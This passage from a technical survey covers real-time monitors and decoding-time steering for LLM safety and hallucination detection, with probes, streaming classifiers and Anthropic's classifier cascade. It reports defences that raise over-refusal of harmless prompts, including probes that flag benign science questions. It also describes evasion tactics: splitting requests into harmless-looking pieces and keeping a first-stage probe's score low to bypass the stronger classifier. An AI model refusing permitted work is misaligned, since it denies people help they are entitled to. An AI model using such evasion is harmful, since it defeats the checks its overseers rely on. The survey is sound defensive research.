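|---|---:|---:|
| First flagged token | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Two flagged tokens in a row | 0.5% | 5% |
| Ten flagged tokens in total | under 0.001% | 54% |
| First flagged sentence | 5% | 39% |

A total of ten is very safe for short responses but works poorly for long ones, because the count never goes down. An operator whose model writes long responses would need a larger *k* or a count over only the most recent text.

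In practice, a detector's errors often come in runs, which changes the ranking. If a detector misreads a passage and flags five consecutive tokens, the rule of two in a row ends the response at the second token, while the rule of ten lets it continue.

The rules also differ in how much harmful text they let through. Waiting for a second consecutive flag delays the stop by one token. Waiting for ten flags can take around 30 words, because FineHarm marks only about a third of the words in harmful responses. In Li and colleagues' tests, raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small *k* for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where wrongly cutting off an answer is the more common problem.

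### Checking at the end of each sentence

*SentGuard* argues against checking every token because fragments carry too little meaning, which makes verdicts unstable and causes false alarms. It also argues that checking every token requires far too many calls to the detector. SentGuard instead waits until a sentence is complete, judges the whole prefix up to that point, and releases the sentence to the user only if the verdict is "safe".

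The objection about computation applies mainly to detectors that write out their verdicts, since a scoring head adds almost no computation per check. The objection about fragments also applies only in part, because a token-level detector judges all the text written so far, of which only the last sentence may be unfinished.

SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes a short structured report on each prefix instead of using a scoring head. The report includes the kind of response, the level of risk, any categories of harm, and a final verdict of "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". An operator can treat "uncertain" as a reason to stop generation or to keep watching.

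SentGuard's training data, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations. To make the partial ones, the developers cut safe responses at varied positions and cut unsafe responses more often around the first sentence with evidence of harm, where the correct verdict changes from safe to unsafe. They trained SentGuard first on full conversations and then on a mixture in which partial ones had four times the weight.

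The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. The first two columns give the percentage of unsafe responses that each detector flags within two sentences, and the other two give the percentage of safe responses that it flags at any point. SentGuard's last value for StreamSafe follows from the published average.

| Test set | Unsafe caught, Qwen3Guard-Stream | Unsafe caught, SentGuard | Safe flagged, Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe flagged, SentGuard |
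|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | 76.6 | 83.5 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Safe-RLHF | 92.0 | 98.3 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| XSTest | 89.7 | 92.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8 | 88.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| StreamSafe | 36.9 | 89.8 | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| Average | 69.6 | 90.5 | 9.3 | 7.4 |

SentGuard is clearly faster, especially on WildGuardTest. The evidence that token-level checks cause more false alarms is weak, because Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flags fewer safe responses on two of the five test sets, and most of its higher average false alarm rate comes from StreamSafe, where SentGuard had trained on similar material. A false alarm rate of 15% on Safe-RLHF would be far too high for a product using either detector, though that test set is much harder than ordinary conversation.

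The first two columns also count any flag within two sentences, even one before the harm. A detector therefore gets credit for reacting to the request, as it does in the Qwen team's timing test.

General-purpose models did worse than either specialist. GPT-5.5, given instructions but no special training, caught an average of 66% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 18% of safe ones. After training on StreamSafe, four Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters all caught between 89.6% and 89.8% of the unsafe StreamSafe responses within two sentences. *SentGuard* concludes that the data and the training method matter more than the base model. Such similar results could also mean that the StreamSafe test is easy for any model trained on similar data.

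Checking whole sentences leaves two known problems of token-level detectors mostly unsolved. The first is false alarms, which *FreoStream* attributes to the detector not seeing the text that comes later. Waiting for the end of a sentence reveals only a little of that text, and an explanation that shows the answer is harmless may come a paragraph later. The second is that a detector can learn to judge the request instead of the answer, as the early HaloGuard 2.0 detector did. SentGuard could learn the same shortcut because it also reads the prompt.

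Sentence-level checks also depend on punctuation, which the chat model writes and the user can influence. *SentGuard* defines a check as taking place at a sentence boundary or at the end of the response. If a user asks for an answer without full stops, the first check may come only when the answer is complete. The buffer would still hold the text until then, so no unchecked text would reach the user, but the user would wait as long as for an ordinary post-generation check. An operator can avoid this by also setting a maximum number of tokens between checks.

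## Probes that read the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes the chat model's hidden states as input. The chat model has already computed these states for the text it has just written, so the operator doesn't have to run a second language model on the same text, as a streaming classifier with a scoring head requires.

### A linear probe

The simplest probe uses the same formula as the scoring heads in streaming classifiers:

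p = σ(w · h + b).

A linear probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ is the logistic function, h is the chat model's hidden state at one token and one layer, and p is the estimated probability of whatever the training labels describe, such as a false statement or a harmful response. The developer runs the model on labelled texts, saves the hidden states, and fits w and b by logistic regression, leaving the model's own weights fixed. If a hidden state had only three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), with w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b would be 0.6 and p would be about 0.65. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. A linear probe works only if the model already represents the property along roughly one direction in that space.

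The developer also has to choose a layer. Early layers contain little information about the meaning of a whole passage, and the last layers mostly encode information about the next token, so a single-layer probe usually reads a layer in the second half of the network. Other designs use several layers. *PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, learns how much weight to give each layer at every token.

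A probe needs very little arithmetic. For a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Getting the hidden states out of the software that runs the model can add more delay than the arithmetic, because a badly timed data transfer stalls the whole model. After a lot of engineering to avoid such stalls, *PGuard* added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time of a model with 122 billion parameters.

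### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings, and computing it takes about ten extra answers per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) move this sampling to the probe's training. For each training question, the model writes one answer with greedy decoding, and the researchers save a hidden state. The model then writes ten more answers, and they compute the semantic entropy of those ten.

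A cut-off splits the questions into low-entropy and high-entropy groups so that the values within each group are as close together as possible. With entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 1.9, the cut-off falls between 0.5 and 1.6. The probe learns to predict each question's group from its saved hidden state. The developer doesn't need to know the right answers and can therefore use any suitable questions.

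The probe's AUROC for predicting high entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, when it used the hidden state near the end of the answer. It was only slightly lower with the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. One pass over the question can therefore replace generating ten complete answers. Xie and colleagues' claim described this family of methods best, but the paper, published two months later in June 2024, removed their need for finished answers. The researchers tested only these two positions, so the results don't show how well a probe would work halfway through a long response.

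The probe might have learned to recognise questions that look hard instead of the model's uncertainty. To test this, Kossen and colleagues added to each trivia question a passage containing its answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained without such passages.

The researchers also compared semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which are trained on answers labelled right or wrong. The two kinds detected wrong answers about equally well on questions from datasets used in training. On new datasets, semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and answer length, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside it. An accuracy probe may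 also learn that the model is weak on a subject in the training data, which doesn't help it judge answers on other subjects.

Sampling ten answers still detected errors better than either kind of probe. A semantic entropy probe also shares the main weakness of semantic entropy, as it misses mistakes the model makes consistently.

### Finding invented names and dates in long answers

A long answer often mixes true details with invented ones, so a single score for the whole answer is of little use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* instead trains probes to score individual tokens. The probes target entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

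To get labels, the researchers had models write long answers full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 entities. In a second test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling process found 729 of them, or 81%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The researchers used these labels for both training and testing, so labelling errors would lower the measured score of even a perfect probe.

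An entity label can also cover too much text. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The training loss therefore combines a term for single tokens with a term for the whole labelled span:

L = (1 − ω) × Σ a_i × BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ BCE(y_s, max p_i in span s).

The weight a_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside entities. If the probe gives the three tokens of a hallucinated span scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the unweighted token losses add up to 4.02, but the span loss is 0.11 because it depends only on the highest score. As in Constitutional Classifiers, ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

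The researchers also trained a stronger version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to the chat model's layers. The adapters make the hidden states more useful to the probe, but they can also change what the model writes. A penalty on these changes kept them small with little loss of accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
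|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the LoRA probe scored 0.90 and semantic entropy scored 0.71. The plain linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, scored 0.87. The probes' advantage was clearest on long answers. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy (0.94) did slightly better than the linear probe (0.92).

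These scores are too low for many uses. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the LoRA probe finds about 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. In an answer with 45 real entities and 5 invented ones, it would flag three or four of the invented ones and four or five of the real ones. The researchers also stopped the model from answering short factual questions whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers meant losing about half of the correct ones.

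Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short answers when both were tested on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, and more training data did not close the gap. A developer who wants to monitor essays or medical advice therefore can't avoid the expense of labeling long answers by training on short trivia answers.

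A probe on one model can also check text written by another if the first model processes that text. The AUROC was then typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. The probe must therefore rely mostly on something other than the writing model's internal uncertainty, perhaps on information about the subject encoded in the first model. Probes on larger models did better, which fits this explanation. An outside company can use probes this way without access to the chat model's hidden states, but running a second model eliminates the saving in compute.

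The labels cover only some kinds of error. The method doesn't reliably cover false connections between real entities, such as crediting a real book to a real author who did not write it, although the labelling process sometimes marks a longer phrase in these cases. The method also doesn't target faulty reasoning or contradictions of a document in the prompt. The results on MATH suggest that the probes detect some errors beyond entities, but they don't show which ones.

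A more flexible probe may help a little. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network and chose the layer by automatic search. On LongFact answers from Qwen2.5 7B, they report that the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. The paper lists the same values for accuracy as for AUROC, so at least one of the two columns is probably wrong.

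### Anthropic's probes for dangerous prompts

Anthropic studied probes as an alternative to the separate models in Constitutional Classifiers that uses less compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. The training data contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

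A probe gives one score per token, but the decision concerns the whole prompt. Averaging over all tokens worked poorly on long prompts, because 20 dangerous tokens among 2,000 hardly change the average. An exponential moving average gives recent tokens more weight:

E_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × E_t₋₁.

The prompt's score is the highest value that E reaches. After a long run of tokens with scores of 0.1, a token with a score of 0.9 raises E to 0.5, a second raises it to 0.7 and a third to 0.8. A short dangerous passage therefore still raises the prompt's score, and by more than a single stray token does.

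This probe did better than a separate classifier that used about 2% of the chat model's compute and worse than one that used 9%. The researchers also retrained a copy of the chat model's last layer as a classifier, which did about as well as a separate classifier using 25%. They put the compute at 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer, but these two figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential.

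The tests covered only prompts, not responses. The human attackers whose prompts are in the test data were attacking different classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues warn that the probes might do worse against people who target them directly.

### A cascade that begins with a probe

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed a weakness of the 2025 version, whose output classifier could not read the user's prompt. Attackers had learned to split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or to disguise the answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. An exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt, resisted attacks better than the two classifiers it replaced but needed 50% more compute.

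The probe for this system uses the hidden states from every layer, and its training examples have one label for the whole exchange. Two changes to the training make it suitable for streaming. First, the raw score z̄_t is an average over the last 16 tokens, so one odd token can't trigger a flag. During deployment, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs to store only one number. Second, the loss gives more weight to the tokens where the score is high:

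L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_k),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens.

Suppose a response has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2 at three points, with weights of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.15, although the probe rated the first two points as harmless. An unweighted average would give a loss of 2.72 and push the probe to flag the first two points too. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.12, almost all of it from the false alarm at the third point.

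This loss, unlike an ordinary loss with copied labels, lets the score stay low through a harmless opening and rise when the harm appears, and nobody has to mark where the harm begins.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small chat model. Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting, or using fewer layers made the probe worse. The probe and the separate classifier shared fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone.

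In the final system, the probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier built on Haiku 4.5, which reads the whole exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe's score is 1.0, which suggests a problem, and the classifier's is −3.0, which suggests none, the combined score is −0.8, equivalent to a probability of 0.31. The table compares the four systems that Anthropic tested. Compute is relative to the previous generation, and an attack counts as successful if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

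| System | Compute | Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation (input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The widely quoted 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. The probe accounts for a factor of only about 8 in the 40-fold reduction. Newer models, more efficient software and the use of two stages had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4 before Anthropic added the probe.

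Anthropic measured the same final system's flag rate at 0.05% on production traffic in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, where classifiers run without affecting what users receive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 version, but the probe doesn't explain the drop, since the two systems that read the whole exchange without a probe had slightly lower rates than the final system. At 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500. These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a detector for all kinds of harm could have a quite different rate.

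The evidence on attacks is encouraging but based on very few successes. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. One attempt succeeded, and nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions. If the final system were only as robust as the cascade without a probe, the expected number of successes would be 1.7, and there would be about a 48% chance of seeing one or none. The results therefore support the claim that the probe let the system use much less compute without making it noticeably easier to attack, but they don't show that it made the system more robust.

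### Systems for broader kinds of harm

Anthropic's probe scores each token with a fixed formula and smooths the scores. *Kelp* adds a memory with about 20 million trainable parameters. The memory starts from a summary of the user's prompt. At each token, learned gates control how much old memory to keep and how much new evidence to write. Generating 1,024 tokens took 23.1 seconds with *Kelp*'s monitor and 22.7 seconds without it.

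Kelp also needs only one label per response. Its training loss trains the monitor to score the first ten tokens as harmless and the last ten according to the response's label. In between, it penalises frequent changes in the harm score and any decrease in it. This assumes that a harmful response never becomes safe again, but a streaming check would already have stopped a response that did.

A probe's accuracy on finished responses can be a poor guide to its performance during generation. On responses to WildGuard prompts, a version with the memory but an ordinary loss had an F1 of 0.84 when only its last score counted, but 0.51 when any flagged token counted. The new loss raised these values to 0.85 and 0.83. On a second dataset, S-Eval, it raised the F1 for any flagged token only from 0.90 to 0.92, so the benefit depends heavily on the data.

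*NExT-Guard* uses a sparse autoencoder to detect unsafe text without training a classifier. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers compared feature activity on safe and unsafe examples and kept about 32 features that best separated them. The risk score is a weighted sum of these features at the current token. The hidden states come from the version of Qwen3Guard that classifies finished responses, so an operator still has to run a second model. The method's success suggests that this version builds up its classification gradually as it processes a response, even though its developers trained it only to classify complete text.

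*NExT-Guard* reports an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses, compared with 77.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, whose hidden states it uses. The whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scores 88.8 and Qwen3Guard scores 63.2. Qwen3Guard averages about three points higher on the other two sets.

*PGuard* retested the method on eight sets of responses and found an average F1 of only 63.4, with a score of 17.9 on XSTest. The retest was not an exact replication, because it took hidden states from the ordinary Qwen3 chat model instead of Qwen3Guard, and the researchers had to choose the thresholds themselves because official settings were not available. Even so, the results suggest that the features don't transfer reliably between models or datasets.

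PGuard trains a small module on the hidden states of a frozen chat model. Its training data labels segments of each response, which takes less work than labelling every token. One version of the module scores each token separately, and two others keep a running summary of earlier tokens. On Qwen3 8B, the version without a summary had an average F1 of 81.5 on responses, and the other two had 84.5 and 85.8. Qwen3Guard, a separate full-sized detector, scored 86.6 in its version for finished responses and 83.0 in its streaming version. A module that reuses the chat model's hidden states can therefore beat the streaming version and nearly match the version for finished responses.

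Of the unsafe responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. As with other early flags, some of these flags may be reactions to a harmful request. PGuard also has a far higher false alarm rate than Anthropic's system. Its versions flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of responses in ordinary, harmless text conversations. A service with a million responses a day would get at least 23,000 false alarms, so PGuard's developers also describe using it as a first stage that passes flagged text to a stronger detector.

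### When a check during generation beats a check at the end

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) uses "probing" for a different technique, SafeProbing, which reads token probabilities instead of hidden states. Zhao, Wang and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes add a warning after writing something harmful, so SafeProbing appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished response and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". Generation stops if that probability is high enough.

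A fine-tuned copy of the chat model runs the checks, while the original model writes the response. The checks happen at a random 20% of the tokens, so a 500-token response gets about 100 checks. This takes much more compute than a linear probe, because each check processes several extra tokens through a full-sized model.

The researchers varied how often they checked. The table gives the percentage of prompts from each of three automated attacks that ended in a response Llama Guard 3 judged safe.

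| Model | When SafeProbing checks | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | never | 26.7 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | only at the end | 28.8 | 33.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | at 5% of tokens | 93.1 | 81.5 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | at 20% of tokens | 96.0 | 87.9 | 95.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | never | 15.2 | 0.8 | 15.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | only at the end | 86.9 | 75.6 | 91.0 |
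| Mistral (7B) | at 5% of tokens | 98.8 | 93.7 | 98.1 |
| Mistral (7B) | at 20% of tokens | 99.0 | 96.2 | 98.3 |

Checking at the end of the response works worst of the three schedules here, even though a finished response should provide the most evidence. On Qwen, the end check misses most cases of two attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that the signal is strongest just after the model writes the harmful part and then fades. By the end of a long response, the text may also be well past the harmful part, and a warning would no longer fit naturally.

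Part of the gain must come from checking more often. The comparison doesn't include the end-only version's false alarms, and that version might have caught more attacks with a looser threshold. But the researchers also compared the scores of harmful and harmless responses on the original Qwen model, and the two groups overlapped much less when the score was the strongest signal from any point in the response. At least for this kind of score, unfinished text seems to be the better input.

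### Topic, access and unfamiliar text

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may not be truth or harm. Kossen and colleagues noticed this when a probe predicted semantic entropy suspiciously well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even from early layers. Many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for different meanings, so the probe could score well just by recognising the form of the question.

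Harm probes can also confuse a request's subject with harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that its probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If most of the chemistry in the training data is dangerous, a direction for "chemistry" will work nearly as well as one for "dangerous chemistry". The second stage can clear many of these false alarms, but an operator who uses the probe alone would refuse more questions from students and researchers. Tests with safe and harmful responses to the same prompt, like those for HaloGuard, would show how much a probe depends on the topic, but most of these papers don't include them.

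The developer also has to fit a new probe for each version of the chat model, but can often reuse the labelled text. In the entity study, a probe on a Mistral model did about as well when its training answers came from Llama 3.1 8B as when they came from Mistral. *Kelp* found that the source of the responses mattered more. A monitor on Qwen3 8B did nearly as well when trained on responses from Qwen3 14B as on the model's own, but noticeably worse when trained on responses from Llama. Fitting is quick, and training Kelp on 9,000 examples took about an hour. Access is a harder problem, because only the provider of a closed model can attach a probe to it.

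The evidence is weakest for inputs that differ from the training data. Most results on detecting harm come from public benchmarks or from attacks aimed at other systems. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a cascade adds a risk, because an attacker who keeps the probe's score low also keeps the exchange from reaching the stronger classifier. Anthropic's test of its final system is the best available evidence that such an attack is difficult, but it covers one company's model and one narrow group of dangers.

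## Using safety and confidence scores to choose the next token

Steering needs a score for each possible next token, not just for the text so far, and the scores have to rank these candidates correctly. If a scorer halves every candidate's estimated chance of leading to a safe response, the steered text doesn't change, because the ratios between candidates stay the same. The same error would make a stopping rule with a fixed threshold end far more responses. Only errors that differ between candidates affect steering. "Yes" and "No" as answers to the bleach question follow the same prompt, so a detector that responds mostly to the request gives them similar scores, which don't help choose between them.

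### The reweighting rule

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, derive the basic rule from Bayes' theorem. The probability that the model writes a token and the response then turns out safe is

P(token, safe | prefix) = P(token | prefix) × P(safe | prefix + token).

Dividing by P(safe | prefix), which is the same for every candidate, gives

P(token | prefix, safe) ∝ P(token | prefix) × P(safe | prefix + token).

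The sign ∝ means the products must still be rescaled to sum to 1. The last factor is 1 minus the future risk of the prefix with the new token added. The table shows an example with three candidates.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Chance of a safe response | Product | New probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
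| Total | 1.0 | – | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Candidate C is the safest, but B becomes the most likely because the model gave B three times C's probability. The products add up to 0.45, which is the chance of a safe response without steering. Steering this one token raises that chance to 0.66.

If the estimates were exact and the system steered every token, the chance of a safe response would rise to 1, and safe responses would keep their relative probabilities. Generating whole responses until one is safe would give the same probabilities. That would take about 2.2 attempts on average in this example, but 1,000 if a jailbreak left only 1 in 1,000 responses safe. Real estimates contain errors, so Yang and Klein don't claim that every steered response will have the desired property.

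### The cost of scoring every candidate

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a causal detector has to process 128,000 candidates at each step, even if it caches the prefix. That adds up to 64 million candidates for a 500-token response. FUDGE uses a small predictor to score only the 200 most likely tokens at each step, or 100,000 for the same response. This usually loses little because the other tokens are improbable, but after a successful jailbreak, the skipped tokens may include the first word of a refusal.

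*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) scores all candidate tokens together instead of one by one. It trains a small language model on texts that begin with a label, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic", and runs it once with each label. Each pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so two passes are enough to score every candidate. Suppose the two labels are equally likely so far, and a candidate has a probability of 0.10 under the wanted label and 0.40 under the unwanted one. By Bayes' theorem, its chance of belonging to the wanted class is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 0.20.

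In one test, a model with 345 million parameters steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. Generating each token took 0.095 seconds, compared with 0.060 seconds without steering.

### Steering before 2024

An earlier method, PPLM, changes the model's hidden states instead of its output probabilities. It uses a small classifier for a property such as topic or sentiment (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019, *Plug and Play Language Models*). At each step, it calculates which change to the hidden states would raise the classifier's score, and moves them in that direction. PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token in Krause and colleagues' test, about 50 times as long as unsteered generation.

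*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) combines the main model with an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. A token gets a high probability only if it is likely under the expert and unlikely under the anti-expert. The method needs only the main model's output, so small experts can steer a much larger model. Liu and colleagues used it to reduce toxicity.

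Unlike earlier methods of this kind, FUDGE predicts how the finished text will turn out. Yang and Klein train its predictor on unfinished texts, each labelled with whether the finished text has the desired property. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete a rhyming couplet in iambic pentameter, and FUDGE raised its success rate from 0% to 44%. In one case, the model needed a rhyme for "fear" and ended the line with "pretty clear", which filled the remaining syllables. A score based only on the text so far would not have favoured "pretty".

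Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, generalise this idea to any reward for a finished response. They train a value function, V, to predict the average reward if the original model continues from a given prefix. They then look for the next-token distribution that best balances a higher V against a larger departure from the original distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The solution is

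P_new(token | prefix) ∝ P(token | prefix) × exp(λ × V(prefix + token)),

where λ sets the strength of the steering. If the reward is 1 for safe responses and 0 for harmful ones, V is the chance of a safe response. For the three candidates above, λ = 2 gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, close to the Bayesian result, and λ = 5 gives 0.06, 0.61 and 0.33. Unlike the Bayesian rule, this one never reduces a possible token's probability to exactly zero.

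Steering single tokens this way barely improved the helpfulness and harmlessness of dialogue. The value functions agreed with human preferences between two responses only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they were trained to predict and 50% for random guessing.

It worked much better to sample several continuations of up to 32 tokens, keep the one with the highest V, and repeat. A block of 32 tokens probably gives the scorer more to judge than a single word. But choosing among eight blocks at each step requires the model to write eight times as much text, and the results were still worse than those from generating several complete responses and keeping the best.

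*Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* called safety analysis during generation "an unexplored area" in April 2024. The paper uses the term to mean monitoring a running model, predicting whether it will become unsafe and reporting this to the user. That definition makes the claim more defensible, because although Krause and colleagues had steered GPT-2 away from toxic text token by token more than three years earlier, steering methods aim to produce text with a desired property and don't report anything to the user. Still, FUDGE's predictor and the value function both estimate how an unfinished text will turn out, and a monitor needs little more than such an estimate and a threshold.

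### Recent methods for avoiding harmful answers

*Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) trains a linear classifier on a chat model's hidden states for 200 questions, half of them harmful. At each step, the system computes the hidden state that each of the model's most likely next tokens would produce, then uses the classifier's scores to choose which token to write. It uses the model's own probabilities only to select the candidates.

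This classifier would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop generation. In pilot tests, the hidden states of compliant answers to harmful questions fell on the harmless side of its boundary, while some refusals stayed on the harmful side. The classifier had learned to recognise harmful questions, and refusals may keep the hidden states closer to those of the question. Its scores can still guide the choice of tokens, because refusals consistently score higher than compliant answers. The paper's text describes choosing the less harmful token, but its formula chooses the one with the highest score, which fits the pilot results.

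Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, answered 42.3% of harmful questions without the defence and 5.3% with it, averaged over three test sets. The defence did not make it refuse more harmless questions. Computing every candidate's hidden state with the full model cut the speed from 41.7 to 21.3 tokens per second. Using a small network to predict the hidden states instead raised the speed to 73.2 tokens per second. This network comes from speculative decoding, a general technique for faster generation, so an undefended model could use it too.

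*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a small safety-trained model to correct a larger one from the same family. The "neuron" in the title is a running total kept outside both models. For the "self-reflection", the larger model rates the prompt once, before answering, from 0 to 10 on severity and three other aspects of risk. The strength of the correction, α, is 0.9 if the combined rating is above 5 and 0.1 otherwise.

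At each token, the system adds the disagreement between the two models' distributions to the running total, which also decays over time. When the total reaches a threshold, the system corrects the distribution and resets the total:

P_new = P_model + α × (P_expert − P_model).

In the bleach example, the main model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.35. Suppose the safety-trained model assigns them 0.05 and 0.85. With α = 0.9, the combined probabilities are 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.80 for "No". With α = 0.1, they are 0.50 and 0.40, so the system, which always picks the most likely token, writes "Yes".

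The next table gives the results, in percent, for three models with and without the defence. PAIR is an automated attack that uses another language model to rewrite the prompt, and GSM8K is a set of maths word problems. XSTest and FalseReject measure how well a model handles harmless prompts that look harmful, though XSTest also contains some harmful prompts.

| Measure | Vicuna (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
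|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successful PAIR attacks | 76.0 → 6.0 | 10.0 → 2.0 | 26.0 → 8.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 21.5 → 17.8 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 93.2 → 93.3 |
| XSTest errors | 14.0 → 18.2 | 15.6 → 21.8 | 13.6 → 15.8 |
| FalseReject score (higher is better) | 79.2 → 65.0 | 22.0 → 16.5 | 60.0 → 45.1 |

The defence clearly makes attacks harder. But results on both over-refusal tests got worse for all three models, even though Shen and colleagues write that the defence doesn't increase false refusals. Qwen3 lost 15 points on FalseReject, a large loss for a model that had less to gain from the defence because it already resisted most of the attacks in the study.

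A threshold of 1.0 also exaggerates the running total's advantage over an ordinary moving average. The disagreement at one token can't exceed 1, so its average almost never reaches that threshold, while a running total easily can. With that threshold and a fixed α, PAIR succeeded 8% of the time with the running total and 72% with the moving average. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates were 2% and 14%.

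Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, change hidden states, as PPLM does, and score no candidates. Their signal is attention entropy. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current hidden state, and their entropy is high when the weights are spread evenly. This is a different quantity from token entropy. The system compares recent attention entropy with its level while the model was reading the prompt, and turns any lasting increase into a control value, C, between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the change that one layer makes to the hidden states by

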